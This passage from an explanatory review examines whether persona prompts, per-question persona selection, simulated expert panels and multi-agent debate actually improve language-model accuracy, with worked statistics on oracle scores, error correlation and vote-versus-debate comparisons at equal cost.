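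GPT-4o could describe a strategist, but this affected its play only when the researchers specified how character traits should translate into moves. Even then, the results were noisy. The rankings from the two questionnaire runs correlated at only 0.28, and a persona with a fear of throwing things away finished fifth in one of them. All the players had personas, so the tournament can't show whether the strategist would have beaten GPT-4o playing without a persona.

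### What weak characters imply about strong ones

A model can play a weaker person without any new knowledge, for example by solving a problem and then changing a digit in the answer. To play a stronger person, it must know or work out something that it would have missed without the persona. So even a model that imitates weak students well may be unable to exceed its normal ability.

When o1 was given a detailed description of a student who was poor at mathematics and told to make mistakes, it still solved almost everything. The description evidently changed the style of o1's answers but had little effect on how it solved the problems. An expert description would probably work the same way, adding confidence and technical vocabulary to whatever solution the model would have reached anyway. Mistral's dice answer, which used a mathematician's method but got the count wrong, may be an example.

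This inference is not certain, because post-training rewards correct answers. A model might not do worse when told to, yet still do better when told to. The strong-student results can't show whether this is true of the best models, which had almost no room to improve on 99%. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 had more room, and they gained three and two points when prompted to act as strong students, but the test had only 100 questions.

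## Can the right persona be chosen for each question?

An average effect near zero can result from gains and losses that cancel out. Suppose a lawyer persona corrected a wrong answer on one legal question in ten and caused a wrong answer on one medical question in ten. A test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions would show no average effect, but using the persona only for legal questions would improve accuracy. Several groups have therefore tried to choose a persona separately for each question.

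### The best persona in hindsight

Zheng and colleagues found that none of their 162 roles significantly raised accuracy overall. They also searched for the best role for each question. They first used the correct answers to pick each question's role, so a question counted as solved if any of the 162 roles solved it. Accuracy with this "oracle persona" was significantly higher than with no role.

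Real users don't know the answers in advance, so the researchers also tried to predict the best role from the question alone. In the first version of their paper, they did this for two older open models, FLAN-T5 and Llama 2. One method picked the role whose wording was most similar to the question. Another used a classifier to identify the question's field, then picked the role in that field with the best results on training questions. They also trained a classifier to predict which roles would succeed, and asked Llama 2 to pick a role for itself.

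The field classifier was right 78.1% of the time. The role classifier scored 33% for FLAN-T5 and 20% for Llama 2, compared with about 1% or less for guessing, but the roles it picked still performed poorly. The role classifier may have learned mainly to recognise easy questions, where the choice of role makes little difference because nearly every role answers correctly.

In the final version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues report that choosing a persona automatically often worked no better than picking one at random, and conclude that the effect of each persona "can be largely random". They had first concluded that personas consistently improve performance, but reversed this after testing newer models.

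More careful matching did not improve accuracy in a later study either. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* tested GPT-4o mini on 1,140 open-ended questions. One method assigned whichever of 38 expert roles was closest in meaning to the question, and another had a second model choose from the closest few. A model judge rated the accuracy of the answers at 3.99 out of 5 for the first method and 4.01 for the second, compared with 4.05 for both a generic expert prompt and no role.

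### How luck produces a high score

A high oracle score seems to show that many questions have a persona that suits them, but luck alone can produce one. Suppose a model always answers 60% of a test's questions correctly and always fails another 20%. On the remaining 20%, it is right half the time by chance, whichever persona it has. Every persona then scores

$$0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.70$$

Now let a researcher pick the best of ten personas for each question after seeing the results. This fails on a coin-toss question only if all ten personas got it wrong, which happens about once in a thousand times:

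$$0.6 + 0.2 \times (1 - 0.5^{10}) \approx 0.80$$

The oracle scores 80% and each of the ten personas scores 70%, even though all ten are equally likely to be right on every question. No method of choosing a persona in advance could therefore expect to beat 70%. An oracle choosing among ten answers from the plain prompt would also score 80%.

Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, works out the general case for systems that choose between models. Let $p_{im}$ be the probability that option $m$ answers question $i$ correctly. The best possible choice in advance succeeds with probability $R_i$, while the oracle, if the answers are independent, succeeds with probability $U_i$:

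$$R_i = \max_m p_{im} \qquad\qquad U_i = 1 - \prod_m (1 - p_{im})$$

If each of ten options is right 10% of the time, $R_i$ is 10% and $U_i$ is 65.1%. Chen estimated the difference using 30 stored answers to each question from each of 11 open models. The difference averaged 0.4 points on GSM8K's school maths problems, 3.5 on harder maths and 5.1 on GPQA Diamond.

Luck also makes an oracle score unstable. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), the score for one pair of models ranged from 95.2% to 98.0% depending on which single answer from each model the researchers kept.

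Even when a model always chooses its most probable next token, so that each persona gives the same answer every time, small differences in wording can still change the answer to an uncertain question. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem with a search over many ways of running a model. On one puzzle benchmark, two thirds of the apparent successes failed when the answer options were reordered.

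Some oracle gaps reflect more than chance. For *The Routing Plateau* (2026), researchers took ten answers to each question from each of nine models and used each model's majority answer. The oracle score stayed close to the score from single answers, so these models differed in which questions they could solve. Even so, the best automatic methods for choosing a model scored below the oracle. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) concludes more generally that having a correct answer in the pool does not prove that a rule applied before answering can find it.

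A researcher can separate luck from real differences by choosing the best option on half of the runs and scoring it on the other half. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) applied this test to the choice of how many answers to include in a vote, and the oracle's apparent gains of 14 and 17 points for two models shrank by only 2.2 and 2.6 points. With the ten equal personas above, the same test would lower the score from 80% back to 70%.

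### Ten attempts against one

In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a method for choosing personas that has the same problem. They gave Llama 3 8B ten personalities, such as high or low extraversion, by changing its internal activity instead of its prompt. For each new question, their method found the most similarly worded question in a reference set and recommended every personality that had solved it. They counted the recommendation as a success if at least one of those personalities solved the new question.

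On MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, this method scored 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for the best single setting. But the method had up to ten attempts at each question and the single setting had one, so the oracle effect may explain some or all of the gain. The test also had only 75 questions.

On GSM8K, the method scored 67.2% despite its extra attempts, while the best single setting scored 72.2%. One possible reason is that the method recommended nothing, and so failed automatically, whenever no personality had solved the reference question. On both tests, the best single setting scored the same as the unmodified model, so apparently no personality raised the score.

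### Letting a judge choose between two answers

Kim and colleagues, who reran the twelve datasets from the early role-play study, avoid having to predict whether a persona will help. Their method, Jekyll & Hyde, gets an answer with a persona and one without, then chooses between them without seeing the answer key. It has four steps:

1. The model names a job that could solve the problem.
2. It answers the question twice, once after "You are a" plus that job and once with no persona.
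3. The same model acts as a judge. It solves the problem itself, compares the two answers and picks one.
4. It judges again with the answers in the opposite order, because model judges can favour whichever answer comes first or second. If the verdicts disagree, it tries again, up to a limit of five attempts, and then returns "Can't answer".

Averaged over the twelve datasets, accuracy in per cent was as follows.

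| Model | No persona | Persona | Jekyll & Hyde |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.2 | 84.7 | 86.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.6 | 73.8 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.1 | 78.4 | 80.3 |

Kim and colleagues highlight an average gain of 9.98 percentage points on GPT-4 over using no persona. The gain over using the persona alone was 1.5 points. Last Letter, a dataset on which GPT-4 did very badly without a persona, accounts for about six of the ten points. On the other eleven datasets, the average gain over no persona was 4.2 points.

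With Llama 3, the persona lowered accuracy on seven of the twelve datasets, by between 0.3 and 3 points. Some of these losses may be due to chance, but they are a good reason to keep the answer given without a persona available.

Kim and colleagues also argue that a persona helps on some questions and hurts on others. On AQuA, the algebra test, adding a persona changed 15.8% of answers from wrong to right and 13.8% from right to wrong. But rerunning an identical prompt also changes answers, and the comparison doesn't control for this.

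The benefit of picking a new job for each question is also unclear. Llama 3 scored 50.7% on AQuA and 46.7% on tracking shuffled objects with jobs it picked itself, and averaged 51.7% and 44.3% with three jobs that the researchers wrote by hand. Its scores varied less with the jobs it picked, but over only three runs.

### Would two plain answers do as well?

A judge can raise accuracy by choosing between any two answers that differ. In the earlier example, a perfect judge choosing between two answers from the same plain prompt would score $0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.75$, five points more than a single answer. To show that the persona caused the gain, the researchers would have to run Jekyll & Hyde with two plain answers and the same judge, but they report no such test.

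They came close when they compared prompt wordings on AQuA with GPT-3.5. In one version, they replaced the persona with a sentence telling the model to solve the maths question correctly. The full method scored 68.9% with this sentence and 69.7% with a persona, a difference of two questions out of 254. On this dataset, at least, having a second answer to judge seems to have helped more than the expert persona did.

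Kim and colleagues compared their method with a vote among four or five plain answers, intending the two to use similar amounts of computation. Accuracy was as follows.

| Dataset and model | One plain answer | Vote among plain answers | Jekyll & Hyde |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA, GPT-4 | 68.2 | 70.9 | 76.9 |
| AQuA, GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 66.1 | 68.0 |
| AQuA, Llama 3 8B | 47.4 | 60.6 | 54.1 |
| Shuffled objects, GPT-4 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 61.7 |
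| Shuffled objects, GPT-3.5 | 34.7 | 34.0 | 42.2 |
| Shuffled objects, Llama 3 8B | 44.8 | 49.9 | 48.6 |

Voting came out ahead on Llama 3 but behind on the two OpenAI models. It greatly improved Llama 3's accuracy on AQuA, so the model's answers without a persona must have varied a lot from run to run, since voting among identical answers changes nothing. A persona would therefore have appeared to change many answers there from wrong to right or from right to wrong even if it had no effect.

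The GPT-4 result on shuffled objects is different because voting added nothing, so two plain answers and a judge would probably not have matched the persona. But a persona can make GPT-4 write out its steps on tasks like this, and asking for the steps directly might have done the same.

Kim, Yang and Jung (2026) follow up with *Persona Switch*, which chooses between the persona's output and the plain output repeatedly while the model writes its answer. The method is again based on the premise that personas help on some questions and not others, so it needs the same control, a choice between two plain outputs.

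### A gate that decides when to use a persona

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* proposes a method called PRISM, which trains a model to decide for itself when persona-style behaviour would help. Training has five stages:

1. For each of 12 personas, the model writes questions that the persona should be good at answering.
2. It answers each question with and without the persona.
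3. It compares the two answers in both orders. The persona wins only if the model prefers its answer both times.
4. The researchers train a gate, a small classifier that predicts from a question whether the persona would win.
5. They train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to reproduce the winning answers without the persona prompt.

The gate reads the model's internal state $h(x)$ after the first layer has processed question $x$, and calculates

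$$R(x) = \sigma(w \cdot h(x))$$

where $w$ is a list of learned weights and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If $R(x)$ is at least 0.5, the adapter switches on. Otherwise the original model answers. PRISM therefore never chooses between a lawyer and a physicist. It chooses between the ordinary model and one adapter that blends all the personas.

The table gives accuracy on MMLU, where persona prompts had lowered the scores of all five models.

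| Model | No persona | Adapter always on | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 67.4 | 71.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 59.7 | 59.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 51.8 | 52.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 52.6 | 52.6 |

PRISM preserved accuracy on MMLU but did not raise it. On Qwen, it preserved accuracy mainly by leaving the adapter off. The gate turned the adapter on for only about 6% of MMLU questions, compared with 73% to 78% of the safety prompts. On the two R1-Distill models, the gate sent at least 97.6% of all questions to the original model. On Mistral and Llama, the adapter did almost no harm even when it was always on, so the gate was hardly needed, and removing the persona from the prompt was apparently enough to preserve accuracy.

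PRISM also raised the model judge's scores on MT-Bench. Llama's score rose from 7.23 to 7.76 and Qwen's from 7.56 to 7.76, though Qwen's gain is small for a test of 80 questions. Qwen's average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 60.3% to 63.7%, about half the gain that expert prompts produced.

The personas may not have caused these improvements. Matched expert prompts lowered Mistral's MT-Bench score from 8.74 to 7.16, yet PRISM, which learned from answers written under such prompts, raised it to 8.99. The gain may have come more from keeping only the answers the model preferred than from the personas. Hu and colleagues could test this by generating two answers to each question without a persona and training an adapter on the ones the model prefers.

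### How to test a persona on one's own task

A fairly simple test can show whether the prompt "You are an experienced tax lawyer" improves answers to tax questions.

1. Collect several hundred real questions with answers that someone can check. Set most of them aside, and use only the rest to decide on the wording of the persona. Kim and colleagues picked their persona wording by its score on AQuA, one of their test datasets, which may have made their results look slightly better than they should.
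2. Write three prompts: a neutral one, the tax lawyer, and a mismatched persona of the same length, such as "You are an experienced marine biologist". If the persona comes with working instructions, such as checking the tax year, put them in all three prompts.
3. Run each prompt several times on every question that was set aside, and average the results. Hide the prompts from whoever marks the answers. Record refusals and technical errors separately, so that they don't pass for bad reasoning.
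4. Credit expertise only if the tax lawyer beats both of the other prompts. With 400 questions, a difference of less than about three points could easily be chance.
5. To test a system that picks a different persona for each question, fix its rule for choosing before running the held-out questions. Score only the answer it picks, and compare it with a system that picks personas at random.
6. Add up the cost of each method, including any calls to choose a persona or judge the answers. Then give the neutral prompt the same budget, for example by taking a vote among several plain answers. If the vote does as well, the persona is not worth paying for.

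## Does a panel of simulated experts contain more than one opinion?

In a simulated panel, one model writes the remarks of several experts, such as a doctor, a statistician and a lawyer, then combines them into a single answer. Human panels work well partly because their members make different mistakes and can catch each other's. The members of a simulated panel all run on the same model, so they may know the same things and make the same mistakes.

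### How one model plays a panel

An early method is Solo Performance Prompting, from Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*. The model writes the whole meeting as one continuous text, in three steps:

1. It lists the participants it thinks the task needs. One of them is always "AI Assistant", who leads.
2. The other participants offer facts and advice from their own fields.
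3. The Assistant drafts an answer, the others criticise it, and the Assistant revises until everyone is satisfied.

The prompt includes two worked examples of this procedure. In one, a "Math Expert" checks attempts to make 24 from the numbers 6, 12, 1 and 1. The expert approves the correct solution but makes an arithmetic error in the check, writing "12 + 12 = 12". In the other, a poet, a computer scientist and a ten-year-old child help write a poem about quantum computers. When GPT-4 later had to write a story that mentioned the last song on Jay Chou's second album, it invited a "Jay Chou Fan", who supplied the song's title before drafting began.

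Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on three kinds of task. It wrote stories that had to include the answers to five or ten trivia questions, and a program searched each story for the answers. It played both sides of a version of Codenames, a game in which one player gives a hint and the other guesses the target words. It also solved logic puzzles about who lives in which house. The table gives average scores as percentages. In "self-revision", GPT-4 criticised and revised its own answer once. The last column gives the scores for a panel limited to the Assistant and one participant called "Expert".

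| Task | Plain prompt | Chain of thought | Self-revision | Full panel | One "Expert" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story, 5 questions | 74.6 | 67.1 | 73.9 | 79.9 | 72.9 |
| Story, 10 questions | 77.0 | 68.5 | 76.9 | 84.7 | 75.9 |
| Codenames | 75.4 | 72.7 | 64.6 | 79.0 | 38.1 |
| Logic puzzles | 57.7 | 65.8 | 60.0 | 68.3 | 64.3 |

The full panel did best on every task, though only with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model gained nothing from it.

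The personas may not be the reason the panel did better. In the story task, the panel stated the trivia answers before starting the story, whereas the chain-of-thought prompt told GPT-4 to "make a plan then write". A prompt to answer the ten questions first and then write the story might have worked as well, but the researchers did not try one.

Much of the apparent advantage of specific personas over a generic expert in the last column comes from unfinished answers. The generic-expert version often stopped in mid-meeting, as if waiting for the user to speak, mostly when a standard system prompt ("You are an AI assistant that helps people find information") came first. Without that prompt, every five-question story reached its end, and the generic expert scored 79.6% against the full panel's 79.8%. In the logic puzzles, 26 of the generic expert's 400 attempts stopped early. If those were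 scored as wrong, excluding them would raise its score to about 69%, level with the full panel.

The full panel kept a lead of about three points on ten-question stories without the system prompt, so specific names may help when a task covers many fields. It also kept a lead over the generic expert in Codenames, but the plain prompt did slightly better than both. Wang and colleagues acknowledge it is unclear how much a persona improves a model's knowledge of a field, and call for experiments to measure it.

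### Separate answers, then a merger

*Multi-expert Prompting Improves Reliability, Safety and Usefulness of Large Language Models* (Do, Duong and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the model invents three experts, each with a one-sentence description, and answers the question separately as each one. The model then merges the answers using a procedure based on the Nominal Group Technique, a method for running human meetings. It lists the points that most of the experts share, resolves conflicts between the experts, adds points that only one expert made, and writes a combined answer. Finally, it chooses the best answer from the combined one and the three originals. It chose the combined answer more than 90% of the time.

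Unlike Wang and colleagues, they tested the same merging procedure on answers written without personas. The table shows the share of answers that a model judge rated true on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions.

| What the model merged | ChatGPT | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one plain answer) | 68.1 | 76.0 |
| Plain answers, one randomness setting | 78.4 | 80.2 |
| Plain answers, varied randomness settings | 72.2 | 81.7 |
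| Answers from one expert persona | 80.5 | 79.3 |
| Answers from three different experts | 89.4 | 87.2 |

This is the best evidence in favour of simulated panels. Merging plain answers helped, and using three different experts added at least five more points on both models. One of the paper's examples suggests why different experts help. When asked about a superstition, a "Superstition expert" and a "Folklore historian" both answered "bad luck", while an "Animal behaviorist" said that the superstition has no real effect. The merged answer was correct because it included the third view, which a majority vote would have discarded.

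The benefit did not extend to reasoning tests. Do and colleagues also gave both models ten multiple-choice tests, and in 17 of the 20 comparisons the panel scored lower than a simple request to think step by step. In computer security, for example, ChatGPT scored 63.6% with the panel and 77.8% when asked to think step by step. College physics was an exception, where the panel scored higher, 45.5% to 37.6%. Do and colleagues note that their merging procedure suits long answers with several viewpoints and may be unnecessary for short ones.

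ChatGPT's TruthfulQA score rose from 88.0% with two simulated experts to 89.4% with three, then fell to 85.9% with five and 84.8% with ten. Ten long answers may be hard to merge, or the later ones may have added little new information.

The effect of roles is even harder to isolate in a large project. In the Virtual Lab, language-model agents played a principal investigator, specialist scientists and a critic, and helped human researchers design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against the virus that causes COVID-19. Laboratory tests can show whether a nanobody binds to its target, but not what the roles contributed, because the design also depended on protein-modelling software and human decisions. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the workflow without the roles.

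### Counting independent opinions

Suppose $n$ panel members each estimate a number, and their errors all have the same variance $\sigma^2$. If the average correlation between two members' errors is $r$, the variance of the panel's average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (n-1)r]$$

The average of $m$ fully independent members would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent members that the panel is worth:

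$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Nine members with $r = 0.5$ are worth $9/5 = 1.8$ independent ones. A hundred such members are worth 1.98, and no panel with that correlation can reach 2, because the formula's value stays below $1/r$. The formula also doesn't account for bias that all members share. For example, if every member overestimates by ten, their average is also ten too high.

For questions with right-or-wrong answers, researchers score each member's answer as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then calculate the correlations between members' scores. These correlations measure how much members tend to fail on the same questions. Agreement alone isn't enough to measure this, because two excellent experts agree nearly all the time even if they share no mistakes.

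The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for votes. Suppose three members answer 100 yes-or-no questions and each gets 30 wrong. In panel A, all three miss the same 15 questions, and each misses another 15 alone. In panel B, the three never all miss the same question, but each pair misses a different 15 together. Any two members share 15 errors in both panels, so $r$ is about 0.29 and the effective number of members is 1.9. But a majority vote gets 85 questions right in panel A and only 55 in panel B. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) also warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number does not predict how accurate a vote will be.

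Repeated answers from one model without a persona have correlated errors too. The imaginary model from the discussion of oracle personas always gets 60% of questions right, always fails 20%, and guesses on the remaining 20%. Its answers have an error correlation of 0.76, so ten of them are equivalent to about 1.3 independent answers. Personas make a panel more independent only if they bring the correlation below that of repeated answers without a persona.

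### Two simulated experts who agree on the wrong answer

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated experts with the two real experts they were imitating. The real experts had separately labelled 825 remarks by tutors according to the teaching technique used, such as giving a hint or praising effort, then discussed their differences and reached a consensus.

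In a preliminary study, the researchers had two GPT-4o agents debate each of the 336 remarks on which the experts had at first disagreed. Each agent was given one expert's original label, and some also received a persona based on that expert's PhD thesis. The debates lasted up to ten rounds and reached the experts' consensus in 47.6% of cases with personas and 52.1% without. About a tenth of the debates never reached a decision and were counted as wrong. If the consensus was always one of the two original labels, choosing between them at random would have scored 50%.

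The 4.5-point difference between the conditions is 15 remarks and may be due to chance, so it does not show that personas did harm. It also gives no sign that they helped, even with a whole thesis to draw on.

GPT-4o then labelled all 825 remarks as each expert, without seeing the real experts' labels. The two simulated experts matched the consensus 40.2% and 41.3% of the time. They disagreed with each other on only 110 remarks, and after they debated those, the final accuracy was still 41.3%. The published figures imply that when the two agreed, they were wrong about 56% of the time.

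He and colleagues also had four models label the same remarks, both in the role of each expert and without a persona. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from about 0.68 to 0.90 between persona conditions within one model, and from 0.48 to 0.64 between different models playing the same expert. Changing the model therefore changed the labels more than changing the expert did. For their main study, the researchers used six models from different developers.

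### How strongly personas' errors correlate

Kappa compares the panel members' answers, whereas Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, measured how strongly their errors were correlated. GPT-5.5 Chat played a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert, who had to decide whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. The error correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.86 depending on the pair, and was especially high between the advocate and the domain expert. At those correlations, the three members are worth between 1.1 and 1.5 independent ones. The members read one another's arguments before giving their final verdicts, which may have made their errors more similar.

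Better prompts did not solve the problem. Rewriting the sceptic's prompt raised the panel's accuracy by five to six points in two runs, but the panel still got 49 of the 120 test questions wrong under every set of persona prompts Ji tried.

More varied personas seem to share fewer errors. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (Upravitelev, Solopova et al., 2026) used 31 personas to judge which of two stories was more like a third. Eighteen were "practitioners", such as a literary critic and a postcolonial critic, and 13 were lay people, including a pirate and a football player. The average error correlation was 0.39 among practitioners and 0.46 among lay people. By the formula, the 18 practitioners are equivalent to about 2.4 independent members and the 13 lay people to about 2.0.

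Voting raised accuracy. With Qwen3 14B, a single persona averaged about 69% on 200 development questions, and a vote among all 31 scored 74.3%. But the main results don't include a vote among 31 answers given without personas, so repetition alone might explain the gain. Expertise did not make individual practitioners better judges. The tour guide had the best average score and the feminist literary critic the worst. A vote among practitioners scored half a percentage point higher than a vote among an equal number of lay people, a difference of one question in 200.

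Picking the best members after seeing the results did not work either. An optimised group of eight personas scored 82.0% on the development questions but 70.5% on new ones, almost the same as the full panel's 70.3%.

*SynthAVE* (2026) separates the effect of changing the model from that of changing its instructions, using a panel of 21 judges that checked labels for online shopping data. The correlation between judges' errors averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The 21 judges together were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The paper concludes that a new prompt adds little compared with a new model family.

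### Different models also make the same mistakes

A panel of different models, rather than personas of one model, can still contain far fewer independent opinions than it has members. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and had them decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

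Even a unanimous panel was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the models had erred independently. Rewording the prompt barely changed the correlation, and asking for a chain of thought raised it to 0.46. Kohli did not test personas, but notes that they could in principle change the pattern. By the same formula, ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset.

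More capable models may share even more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues had models choose the better of two responses. They made ten judges from five small open models, using two prompt styles for each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong.

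Independence is useful only if the panel's members are also accurate, so a panel of weaker models isn't necessarily better. When Hossain and colleagues combined six advanced models with five small ones, the effective number rose to 3.8, but the vote scored 91.5%, below the 93.3% that the three strongest models achieved on their own.

Two more papers found that models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Because forecasts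 can be averaged, the formula applies fairly directly, and the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

Assigning different models to different roles does not guarantee independent opinions. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a panel in which an advocate and a challenger quoted evidence about a claim, and an auditor judged each quotation without knowing which side had proposed it. The outcome depended largely on the auditor's model and hardly at all on the other two. Using an auditor from another model family did not make the panel's findings more independent of a single judge's. The single judge was right on 186 of 300 claims. Taking a vote of five readings by the same judge raised this to 196, and having the panel correct the judge's verdicts raised it to 195 at a similar cost.

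### Where personas do add variety

Personas can share mistakes and still say different things. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) reports that, in a simulated social network with 145,090 posts and comments, a classifier could identify which of 43 personas had written a text 32.6% of the time, 14 times the rate expected by chance.

Personas can also broaden the content of open-ended answers. In *More Is Not More* (2026), a one-sentence occupation made the opinions of all seven models clearly more diverse, and longer descriptions added less. The models gave fewer opinions with detailed personas, about 204 per question instead of 338, but these covered more distinct categories. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ideas from 99 people with ideas from 99 separate model sessions. Without personas, the models'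 ideas were less diverse than the people's. Personas raised their diversity to about the human level, and personas of ordinary people worked better than personas of creative fitness entrepreneurs.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), people and models played games in which they sometimes had to give different answers from one another. Even with personas based on 50 of the human players, the models were much worse than the people at giving different answers.

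A simulated panel is therefore more useful for suggesting points to check than for confirming an answer by agreement. A panel with a nurse and an accountant might raise a staffing problem and a tax problem that an answer without role-play would have missed, and the user can look into each. If all the members recommend the same plan, their agreement may add little evidence beyond a single recommendation.

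Anyone who still wants to count a panel's votes can first measure its independence. They can ask each persona a set of questions with known answers, ask the plain model the same questions an equal number of times, and compare the two error correlations and the accuracy of the two votes. In Kohli's data, the effective number settled after about 200 questions.

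## Does debate between role-assigned agents beat independent answers at equal cost?

Agents that run on the same model make many of the same mistakes, so taking a vote among them helps less than it seems to. A debate might still help, because an agent with a sound argument could persuade the agents that made a mistake. But a debate also produces many answers, so a fair test compares it with a vote among the same number of independent answers.

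### One debate, round by round

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the protocol that most later studies follow. In one example, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The correct total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. Two copies of GPT-3.5 debated the problem as follows.

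1. Each agent answers alone. The first sets up the wrong equation, tries some values and settles on 225. The second gets 595.
2. Each agent receives the other's answer and a request for an updated response. The first now accepts that there are 140 rubies, but subtracts 35 again when it counts the emeralds and gets 560. The second keeps 595.
3. The agents read the updated answers, and both give 595.

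If the agents still disagree after the last round, the most common answer wins.

In most of their tests, Du and colleagues used three agents and two rounds. On 100 GSM8K problems, a single answer was right 77% of the time, a majority vote 81% and a debate 85%. The gap between debate and voting was wider on arithmetic expressions with six numbers, at 81.8% to 69.0%. But each debate generated six answers, while each vote apparently used only three.

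### What nine answers are worth

Suppose a model chooses between two options and is right with probability $p$, independently each time. For odd $n$, a majority of $n$ answers is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each answer is independently right with probability $p = 0.6$, a majority vote among three answers is right 64.8% of the time, and a majority vote among nine is right 73.3% of the time. Three agents debating over three rounds write nine answers. If the debate were right 70% of the time, it would beat a vote among three independent answers but lose to a vote among nine.

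In practice, voting gains less than this, because repeated answers from one model are not fully independent. Voting also lowers accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong. With $p = 0.4$, a majority of nine independent answers is right only 26.7% of the time.

Debating agents also have to read. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many independent answers use as many tokens as a debate. With $K$ agents and $T$ rounds, in which each agent reads the others' latest messages, the number is

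$$KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r$$

where $r$ is the answer's share of the tokens in one question and answer. If the question takes 100 tokens and the answer 300, $r$ is 0.75, and three agents over three rounds cost as much as $9 + 12 \times 0.75 = 18$ independent answers. Reading is usually cheaper than writing, so the fairest rival for this debate is a vote among somewhere between nine and 18 answers.

If each agent can handle only a fixed amount of text, reading other agents' messages also leaves less room for reasoning. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a vote then does at least as well as a debate, unless those messages help an agent solve problems it could not have solved alone.

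### Debate against nine independent answers

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debates with votes of the same size on 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, and this was compared with a vote among nine separate answers from that model. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with 100 questions per task. In the last column, each debating agent also had a persona.

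| Task | One answer | Vote among nine | Debate | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 90.6 | 91.5 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 88.5 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 75.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 73.9 |

Debate scored higher than a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA. But it did no better than a vote among nine independent answers, which scored 2.3 points higher than debate on CommonsenseQA and did not differ significantly on the other three tasks. Debate generated about as much text as voting, but it used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long because the agents kept rereading one another's responses.

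In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debate with a vote among the answers that five agents wrote before reading one another's. Across seven tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% with a single answer, 73.8% with the best of nine debate designs and 76.9% with the vote. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%, respectively. The vote took less than half as much compute as any of the debates because it used only their first round.

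### Why the discussion adds so little

Choi and colleagues explain their result with a model in which agents treat every answer they read as evidence, whatever argument comes with it. Picture an agent's belief as an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so that it gives the right answer 60% of the time. The agent reads an answer from a peer that is also right 60% of the time, and adds a matching ball. Its belief becomes either 4/6 or 3/6, and the average is

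$$0.6 \times \tfrac{4}{6} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{3}{6} = 0.6$$

After debating, an agent is no more likely to be right than before. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The agents also become more alike as they take in one another's answers, so a vote after the debate draws on less independent evidence than a vote before it.

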